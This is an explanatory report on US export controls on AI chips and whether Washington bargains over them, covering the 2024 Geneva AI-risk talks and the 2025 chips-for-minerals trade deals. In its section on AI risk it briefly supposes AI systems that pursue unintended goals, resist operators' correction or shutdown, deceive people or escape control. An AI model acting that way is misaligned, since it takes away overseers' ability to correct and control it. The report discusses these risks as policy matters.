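# AI chip export controls as a bargaining item in US–China talks on AI risk

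## What do the export controls cover, and what are the talks about?

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory those chips need, and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods, software or services abroad. The government often presumes that it will refuse a licence for China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls, and issued the first of the current series in October 2022. When BIS issued the latest in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

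The United States and China also hold talks on the dangers of AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new dialogue, which began that September. The controls and the talks are formally separate. But China wants the controls eased, and some people in Washington want China to accept limits on how it develops AI, so the idea of trading one for the other often comes up.

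### Chips, memory and lithography

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers using examples, and both training and everyday use require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of these operations at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs such chips, and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them.

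A fast processor sits idle when data reaches it slowly, so chips such as Nvidia's H200 carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Lithography machines are used earlier, in the factory, to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Finer patterns fit more circuits into the same area. Factories make the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines they buy from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections to earlier rules, describes lithography as a critical technology for making advanced chips.

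US export controls cover finished AI chips, the machines that make processors, and the memory that processors need. A country that cannot buy the chips can try to make its own, but it then needs the machines and the memory. A concession on one of the three would be quite different from a concession on another. Finished chips add computing power as soon as they are installed, while machines add very little at first but then let a country produce chips for years without another country's permission.

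Computing power matters because it limits how quickly developers can train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore need 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training would take just under six months with 10,000 chips and about eighteen days with 100,000.

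A developer with fewer chips can still train a model, but gets fewer attempts and has to find more chips to run it for customers. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so computing power limits pace and scale but doesn't set a fixed ceiling. The controls still target computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as an effort, since October 2022, to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that the most advanced models require, for both military and civilian purposes.

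### How a control works

BIS's list of controlled goods gives each category a number and sets a performance threshold for chips. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Sellers need a licence to send chips that meet the threshold to certain destinations, including China, which belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that sellers also need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country.

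How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it good reason not to, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits. In its 2024 corrections, BIS kept a general presumption of denial for Chinese firms under its rules on supercomputers and chipmaking, but allowed case-by-case review for less sensitive chips. It also allowed case-by-case review for chipmaking tools where an uncontrolled tool performs the same function, because refusing a licence in those cases might not help national security.

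BIS also keeps a list of named firms, the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply these firms, often even with goods that others can buy without one. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is probably the best known.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also apply to certain foreign-made items if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need a US licence even if no American company made it and it never enters the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule left this worldwide reach in place for advanced chips.

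A negotiator could in principle offer to loosen any of these parts. BIS could quickly raise a threshold, soften a review policy or take a firm off the list, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change the rules without prior notice or public comment. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relied on that power and took effect the day it was published. BIS can tighten the controls just as quickly, so a Chinese negotiator would have reason to ask how long any relaxation would last.

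### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS sets its thresholds mainly in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The factor of two is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so for its chips one can simply multiply the speed by the bit length.

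For the H200 the speed on 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. The H200 thus has a TPP of about 15,800 either way. That is the reason for including the bit length: a chip that doubles its speed by working with cruder numbers does not appear twice as powerful. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high as these, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers as zeros. BIS does not count that shortcut.)

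The October 2023 rules introduced TPP to replace a similar measure. The law firm Wiley lists the main thresholds in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whether or not it is meant for data centres. A data-centre chip can be controlled from a TPP of 1,600 if it has enough performance per unit of silicon area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold.

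### The main rules, and what China can buy today

The US first expanded the controls a year after the original rule, as Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes. Later amendments have mostly tightened the limits.

| Date | What the rule did |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Introduced controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the tools for making advanced chips |
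| 17 October 2023 | Set thresholds in TPP and extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| 2 December 2024 | Put high-bandwidth memory itself under control and covered more chipmaking tools |
| 15 January 2026 | Moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| 16 November 2026 | Required licences for chips in overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned customers |

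The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. The November rule also applies TPP to data centres, with an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP for one data centre or several linked ones, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

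Buyers in China can currently get chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second if BIS approves the sale. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. BIS requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent US laboratory must also test samples before the chips are exported.

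The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. The H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before they go on to China.

The presumption of denial remains for chips above those limits. Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP, is well above them. The presumption also still applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China, even for an H200. High-bandwidth memory sold separately and the most advanced lithography machines also remain controlled.

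However, China's chip purchases no longer match what the US allows. Washington has approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described a plan in Beijing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency in the longer term. By November Beijing was withholding approval for imports on a large scale. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

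Nvidia then told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing's import policy, rather than a US refusal, seems to be blocking the chips already in Hong Kong.

### What "AI risk" means in the talks

The phrase "AI risk" covers several dangers that have little in common. After the May 2026 summit, US officials stressed misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from them. Both governments have an obvious interest in preventing such misuse.

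In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), technology policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to an April 2026 announcement by the American AI company Anthropic. Its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and the company decided not to release it to the public. A tool that finds such weaknesses can help people carry out cyberattacks as readily as it helps them defend against them. The analysts also want the governments to discuss models that make it easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure simply by making errors.

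Another worry is loss of human control, which could happen without a malicious user. An AI system might pursue something its operators did not intend, and they might be unable to correct or stop it. Technical subjects for discussion include alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend, and ways to confine a model to a safe environment. Governments could exchange ideas on how to test for such failures before a model is released.

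The two sides have a joint public position on one subject, nuclear command. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and each had its own reasons for the policy.

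### Linkage and "chips for safety"

The nuclear statement involved no linkage, the practice of making a concession on one issue depend on a concession on another. In a "chips for safety" deal, by contrast, the United States would ease some of its export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Those commitments might cover, for example, how Chinese developers test their models or which models they release.

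MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such exchange. They want the two governments to share methods and information in parallel, without either side making its safety measures conditional on the other's, and to discuss export controls in a separate forum. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, since that is the purpose of the controls. This approach would keep the talks simple, but it assumes that both sides will keep the issues separate. China could still make its cooperation on safety depend on concessions on chips, even if the United States refused to discuss them.

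Two questions remain. The first is whether an American government could ever offer to ease the controls in return for safety commitments, given the opposition to easing them in both parties. The second is whether refusing to negotiate over the controls doomed the talks. Even if it did, refusing may have been the only position that Washington's politics allowed.

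## Did refusing to discuss the controls doom the Geneva talks of 2024?

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI risk. No second round followed before Joe Biden left office in January 2025. People who blame Washington's refusal to bargain over chip export controls can mean that it made the meeting unproductive, because Chinese officials would not talk seriously about safety while the controls stood, or that it prevented a second round. The two claims need separate evidence, because a poor first meeting can still lead to another.

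### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks go back to a summit between Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. After such meetings, each government publishes its own short official summary, called a "readout". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result and pointed out that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

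Both presidents raised the controls at the same summit. Biden told Xi that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). Yet he also named AI as a field for cooperation and agreed to the talks, four weeks after BIS had tightened its chip rules. Export controls were a separate agenda item, and the American readout lists their enforcement among the subjects on which officials would keep consulting each other.

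Washington did lift one restriction the day after the summit, when it took a Chinese police laboratory, the Institute of Forensic Science, off the Entity List. Ching (2023), in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*, quotes the American explanation that the listing was "a barrier" to cooperation against synthetic drugs. A senior Commerce Department official later testified that China had been unwilling to cooperate until the institute came off the list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. The case did not involve chips, but Chinese diplomats had recently succeeded in withholding cooperation until Washington lifted a restriction, which makes it more plausible that they tried something similar over AI. However, neither government's account of the Woodside summit includes such a condition for the AI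 talks.

Chinese specialists did expect the controls to come up. In January 2024 Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing drew up a list of possible topics, which CSIS, another Washington think tank, published in English as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They proposed that the two countries share their experience of governing AI, compare ways to identify AI-generated video and text, work together against crime and terrorism, and avoid misusing export controls in ways that disrupt AI supply chains. The controls come last on the list, and Wang and Zhu don't make the other topics depend on them.

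Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in April 2024 to hold the Geneva meeting. Just before it took place, an American official ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research, and told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024, *US technology protection policies will not be up for negotiation*). Refusing to negotiate over the policies is narrower than refusing to discuss them. According to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, the official also said that Washington was open to starting a channel to discuss "these issues", apparently meaning the same policies.

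Han reports that the Americans expected no joint statement or specific results from the meeting, only an exchange of views on technical risks and on what each country means by "risk" and "safety". They also planned to raise concerns about China's military and security uses of AI. One official said another reason to meet was that third countries would take American ideas about AI more seriously if they saw Washington engaging with Beijing.

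Beijing had other aims. The Institute for China-America Studies, a think tank that Han quotes, expected China to prefer talks about developing AI together. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. Washington had ruled out joint development and relief from the controls before the talks began. The Chinese representatives asked for both anyway, proposing joint research projects and trying to reverse the tightening limits on technology, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

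### Who attended, and what each government published

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Its other members came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China. Press reports before the talks had mentioned only his ministry and the state planning agency on the Chinese side, but according to the White House readout, China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

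The US Commerce Department, which writes the export controls, had officials at the talks. China's Ministry of Commerce, which usually handles trade disputes with Washington, is on neither government's list of participants. If Beijing had come to bargain over chips in detail, it would probably have sent the ministry, though diplomats could deliver a protest without it. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, describes the participants as mid-level officials. People of that rank could hardly have changed either country's export policy on the spot.

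The two governments published separate readouts the next day. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and diplomats often use "candid" when the sides have disagreed. The White House wrote that the delegations had exchanged perspectives on AI safety and risk management, and that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

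The Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its account of the talks on WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter, translated it. According to this account, both sides presented their views on the risks of AI and the measures they were taking, and they reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed at Woodside. China wanted the United Nations to lead on global governance, and it took "a stern stance" on American restrictions.

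*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the two governments' readouts. Each government publicised its own complaint and left out the other's. Neither mentioned a refusal to discuss safety, but this is limited evidence that there was no refusal, because governments rarely advertise a failed meeting and a delegation can "present its views" by reading out a prepared text.

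### The report of a Chinese refusal

The most damaging account of the Geneva talks appeared two years later in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, published on 9 May 2026, five days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing. Citing "those familiar with the talks", the magazine reported that America had sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China had sent political officials who would not discuss safety unless Washington first removed its controls on advanced chips.

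The magazine does not give these people's nationality, but they were probably American. Their contrast between the delegations favors the American one, and in the next sentence the magazine reports American diplomats' complaint that China manipulates dialogue for political gain. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official whom the magazine names, suggests that China's stated worries about AI safety are performative. The witnesses may still be right, and anyone who sat in the room would know far more than someone working from the readouts. But they spoke anonymously and long afterwards, when the question of who was to blame for 2024 affected how Washington should approach a new round.

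Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published the same month, gives a milder account, also drawn from people familiar with the discussions. It reports that many on the American side were dissatisfied. Some complained privately that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks never seriously addressed the risks of the most advanced models. In this account, the Chinese concentrated on criticising American restrictions but did not make their removal a condition for continuing. Frustrated listeners might nonetheless have described lengthy protests as if they were a refusal to go on until the other side gave way.

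Chinese accounts include the protest but no refusal. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a Global Times article, quoted Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, as saying that the Chinese representatives had pointed out "inappropriate actions" by the United States. The article blamed Washington for treating AI as a contest, but it also reported that some Chinese experts saw the meeting as a positive sign. Global Times is state-run, however, and would have its own reasons to leave out an ultimatum.

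Some of the disagreement may come from what each side counts as AI safety. The Geopolitechs article draws on its writer's experience of unofficial exchanges between Chinese and American experts. It reports that the Chinese bring up chip restrictions together with model registration, content rules and copyright in training data, while the Americans talk about models that might deceive people or escape control. Wang and Zhu had likewise put export controls on a list of governance topics. A Chinese official could therefore raise chips as part of a discussion of AI risk, and an American official could think he was changing the subject.

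### Other explanations

Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution in Washington, explained the failure without mentioning chips. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Other possible causes include the exclusion of China by the United States from a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models.

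| Explanation | What one would expect if it were right |
|---|---|
| Washington would not bargain over chips | China avoids talks and statements on AI risk for as long as the controls stay in place |
| The delegations and their expectations did not match | A poor first meeting, then a second with better preparation or different people |
| Washington never wanted a result | No agreement, whether or not chips were on the agenda |
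| The US excluded China from the institutes' network | Relations on AI worsen after the exclusion |
| The US presidential election | Delay as the vote approaches, then a fresh decision by the new administration |
| Suspicion over Taiwan | China breaks off the talks soon after an arms sale or an official visit |

Hass's explanation fits what officials said beforehand, since the Americans had announced an exchange of views and the Chinese came asking for joint research. But it partly overlaps with the chip dispute, because the two sides also had different expectations about the controls. More preparation would have started that dispute earlier without settling it. The governments had also done some preparation. Han reports that they discussed the agenda several times between the Woodside and Geneva meetings.

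The complaint that China sent the wrong people is harder to judge. Its delegation list included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, as well as diplomats. But the lists give institutions without describing anyone's expertise, and a science ministry can send a generalist. Even if the complaint is right, a government can change its delegation between rounds, so a mismatch would better explain a thin discussion in May than the lack of a second meeting.

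Washington's modest aims almost entirely explain the lack of an agreement, since officials had said they were not seeking one. A fairer measure of success is whether the talks continued, a test that Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, proposed at the time in a remark quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. It is less clear how much Washington wanted them to continue. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, said in June 2024 that Washington was interested in further talks, and suggested that the governments could exchange information on aligning advanced models with human values. But officials who mainly wanted other countries to see them engaging with Beijing had already got much of what they came for.

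China's exclusion from the network came too late to explain much. When the United States hosted the network's meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 without inviting China, six months had already passed without a second round of talks. Beijing may have resented the plan earlier, because Washington had announced it in May, but China kept making agreements about AI that autumn.

The election is a more likely explanation, at least for the later period. A week after Geneva, Harjani warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and he also expected the controls to remain a source of friction. In November a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI. Sullivan said that he had none, and that the new team would make its own decisions. The new administration was then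 relatively unenthusiastic about the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, and for most of a year the two governments' dealings over AI centred on chip controls and computing power. The election does less to explain the summer and autumn of 2024, when the Biden administration was still negotiating with China on other matters and had good reason to want a result before it left office.

### What China agreed to while the controls stood

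Washington did not ease its chip controls in 2024. If Beijing had strictly required their removal before dealing with the United States on AI risk, it would have refused such dealings all year.

On 27 and 28 August, Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing. Wang urged the United States to end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology. But according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides also agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) refers only to next steps on AI safety and risk. So the public commitment to another round came from the Chinese side, three and a half months after its officials had supposedly refused to discuss the subject.

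The ministry complained about technology and agreed to more AI talks in the same document, without making one depend on the other. Beijing may still have been waiting for US concessions on chips, since "at an appropriate time" left the date open.

The two presidents went further when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said that Xi had again objected to the controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and that Biden had again defended them. Sixteen days later, BIS extended the controls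 to high-bandwidth memory.

Beijing seems to have changed its position to reach the agreement. In May, Zhao had told Han that Chinese policy experts favoured keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons but that the leadership found the topic "politically unappealing". A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently declined to join a similar statement at a conference in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the shift, saying only: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Xi's change of position was not a response to a concession on chips.

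This is weak evidence about promises that would demand more of China. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, so the statement probably did not require China to give up anything it had planned. Sharing the results of safety tests, or holding back a powerful model from release, would be a much greater sacrifice, and Beijing could well ask for chips in return. Cooperation at the United Nations, where each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024, is also weak evidence, because China prefers to deal with the subject there and the American resolution, at least, was non-binding.

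### The dialogues that China did suspend

For comparison, China has broken off talks with the United States on other shared dangers. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on illegal immigration and criminal cases, as listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It also stopped talks on climate change and drugs, according to *China announces countermeasures, sanctions on Pelosi* (2022), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK. Biden and Xi restored the military talks and the cooperation on drugs only at Woodside, fifteen months later.

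China did something similar two months after Geneva. Officials from the two countries had discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, and the United States wanted to meet again. On 17 July 2024 Beijing turned the offer down because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the responsibility lay fully with the United States (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

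In both cases Beijing announced the break, blamed Washington and gave Taiwan as the reason. It made no such announcement about the AI talks, and it agreed to a second round of them six weeks after breaking off the nuclear talks. Taiwan is therefore a poor explanation for the lapse. A deliberate Chinese walkout over chips is also a poor explanation, since Beijing had publicly announced its earlier walkouts and did not announce one here.

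The comparison also gives the American witnesses some support. As The Economist points out, China closed the climate dialogue, which dealt with a common danger, because of an unrelated grievance. The fentanyl case suggests that it could also hold out for a concession and then cooperate once it had one. A private condition in Geneva would be consistent with this behavior. But there is no known instance of new chip controls leading Beijing to close a channel. The first controls, in October 2022, are a weak test because Beijing had already shut so many channels that August. The October 2023 controls are a better test, and the Woodside summit went ahead four weeks after them.

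### Would an offer on chips have changed anything?

The controls may have harmed the talks even if no Chinese official ever made them a condition. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts doubt that Washington wants mutual security when it treats China as a rival and keeps tightening restrictions on hardware. They suspect that the safety proposals are meant to hold China back. If this distrust kept the Chinese delegates from engaging, putting the controls on the agenda would have achieved little. Washington would have had to ease them, perhaps considerably.

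Some of the distrust would probably have survived even that, because better access to American chips would not directly address several other objections. Zhao told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner, and that the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century still make officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place. Geopolitechs reports a fear that joint testing of models could be used to spy on Chinese companies. Some analysts also worry that an arrangement between the two powers would weaken China's claim to represent developing countries.

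No American official made an offer on the controls in 2024, so nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to one. The record rules out the strictest version of the claim, that China would do nothing about AI risk with the United States until the controls were lifted, but not a softer version, that China would have done more in exchange for concessions on them. Establishing what the delegates said to each other in Geneva would take an official transcript or a participant willing to be named. On present evidence, the controls probably soured a meeting from which neither side expected much, and the change of administration probably did more to end the dialogue.

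Even if The Economist's witnesses are right, discussing the controls would not have saved the meeting. By their account, the Chinese officials wanted the controls lifted, and Chhabra and Center could not have given them that.

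## Has Washington ever traded chip controls for something else?

Washington had historically kept security-related export controls out of trade talks, especially with China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). In line with that practice, an American official said before the 2024 Geneva meeting that technology protection was not up for negotiation. Washington had taken a Chinese police laboratory off the Entity List in 2023 to get help against fentanyl, but that case did not involve chips. Then, in July 2025, two members of Trump's cabinet said on the same day that they had bargained with a chip control in talks about minerals. The administration suspended another control that autumn and relaxed a much older one in December.

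### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay under the American thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need licences for the H20 anyway, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The department said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", but reversed itself three months later.

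The two countries were in a trade war at the time. US tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. China, which dominates the supply of rare earths, had also restricted exports of some of them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use, often as magnets, in phones, weapons and electric vehicles. Trade officials met in Geneva in May 2025, a year after the AI talks there, and in London in June. After London, Washington announced it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to rare earths.

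Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the United States would ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese minerals. On 9 June a senior administration official said that the United States was willing to lift controls on certain chips if China approved mineral exports. Two days later Treasury Secretary Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*, 2025). He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was tightening the controls.

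On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The next day Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked again about a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). He also told CNBC that the Americans had promised China that sales would resume as part of the magnets deal, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, agreed that it was "part of the overall trade negotiation".

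Bessent's June and July statements are hard to reconcile. The July statement may be less reliable, because by then the administration had a reason to describe the reversal as a bargain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump days earlier, and critics in Congress were calling the decision a favour to him. Bessent also argued that if Huawei already made an equivalent chip, the ban only cost Nvidia sales, which would be a reason to lift it even without a bargain. Beijing did not confirm a trade. Its foreign ministry responded to the news with its usual complaint about Washington "politicizing" technology.

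Still, the H20 was probably part of the minerals bargain. The official described the exchange on 9 June, five weeks before the reversal, when nobody had to defend it. BIS also restricted sales to China of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out chips, in May and lifted the restriction on 2 July, as S&P Global reported. However, Lutnick gave no details, and it is unclear how much the chip contributed to the result.

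In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under the licences. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down, according to Fortune (2025). The deal was with the companies, and China gave nothing in return. In an interview, Bessent called it a "beta test" for other industries and denied that Washington was selling its security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). "There are no national security concerns here," he said, because the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack".

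In June he had called the same chip "very upper-end". If officials call a chip powerful when they want credit for restricting it and obsolete when they want to sell it, foreign governments will struggle to tell which controls Washington considers essential. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking tools if Washington was willing to trade away its own restrictions.

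### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

BIS issued the affiliates rule on 29 September 2025. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed firms together owned at least half. It covered about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (2025). The rule did not change any chip threshold, but it mattered for AI because it made it harder for listed companies such as Huawei to work through affiliates. Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) describes this as a purpose of the rule.

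China responded on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths and related goods, which it meant to apply worldwide. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and new controls on critical software. Negotiators agreed on terms in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

The resulting trade truce is the clearest exchange of controls for controls on record, because both governments described it in nearly the same way. In the account published by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year, and China would in return suspend its measures of 9 October for the same period. Each would also suspend its charges on the other's shipping for a year. Bessent, who had denied a quid pro quo in June, now said on television that Washington was suspending the rule "in return for"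 the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing system, in remarks quoted by Kharon, a sanctions research firm.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists further Chinese commitments. China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, drop its investigations of American chip companies, and stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America. It would also buy 12 million tons of soybeans by the end of 2025 and at least 25 million tons in each of the next three years. The United States also cut the tariffs that Trump had imposed on Chinese goods over fentanyl by ten percentage points. The tariff cut was thus the counterpart to China's fentanyl promise, the only one about public safety, and Washington did not need to use the export controls to obtain it.

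The two accounts differ on how much China gave up. The White House wrote that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October measures and to "study and refine specific plans". China's later actions were closer to MOFCOM's version. For example, Beijing suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026, rather than repealing it.

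China met much of its measurable commitments. By February 2026 it had bought the first 12 million tons of soybeans, and Bessent said rare-earth magnet deliveries were at about 90% of what Washington expected, according to Asia Times.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thought China got the better deal. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), he argued that a freeze helps whichever side is catching up, since China can use the pause to work around the controls. He also thought China's October measures were disproportionate to the rule that provoked them, and saw them as a warning against any new American restriction. His argument about the freeze depends on how long it lasts, and both governments have now extended it.

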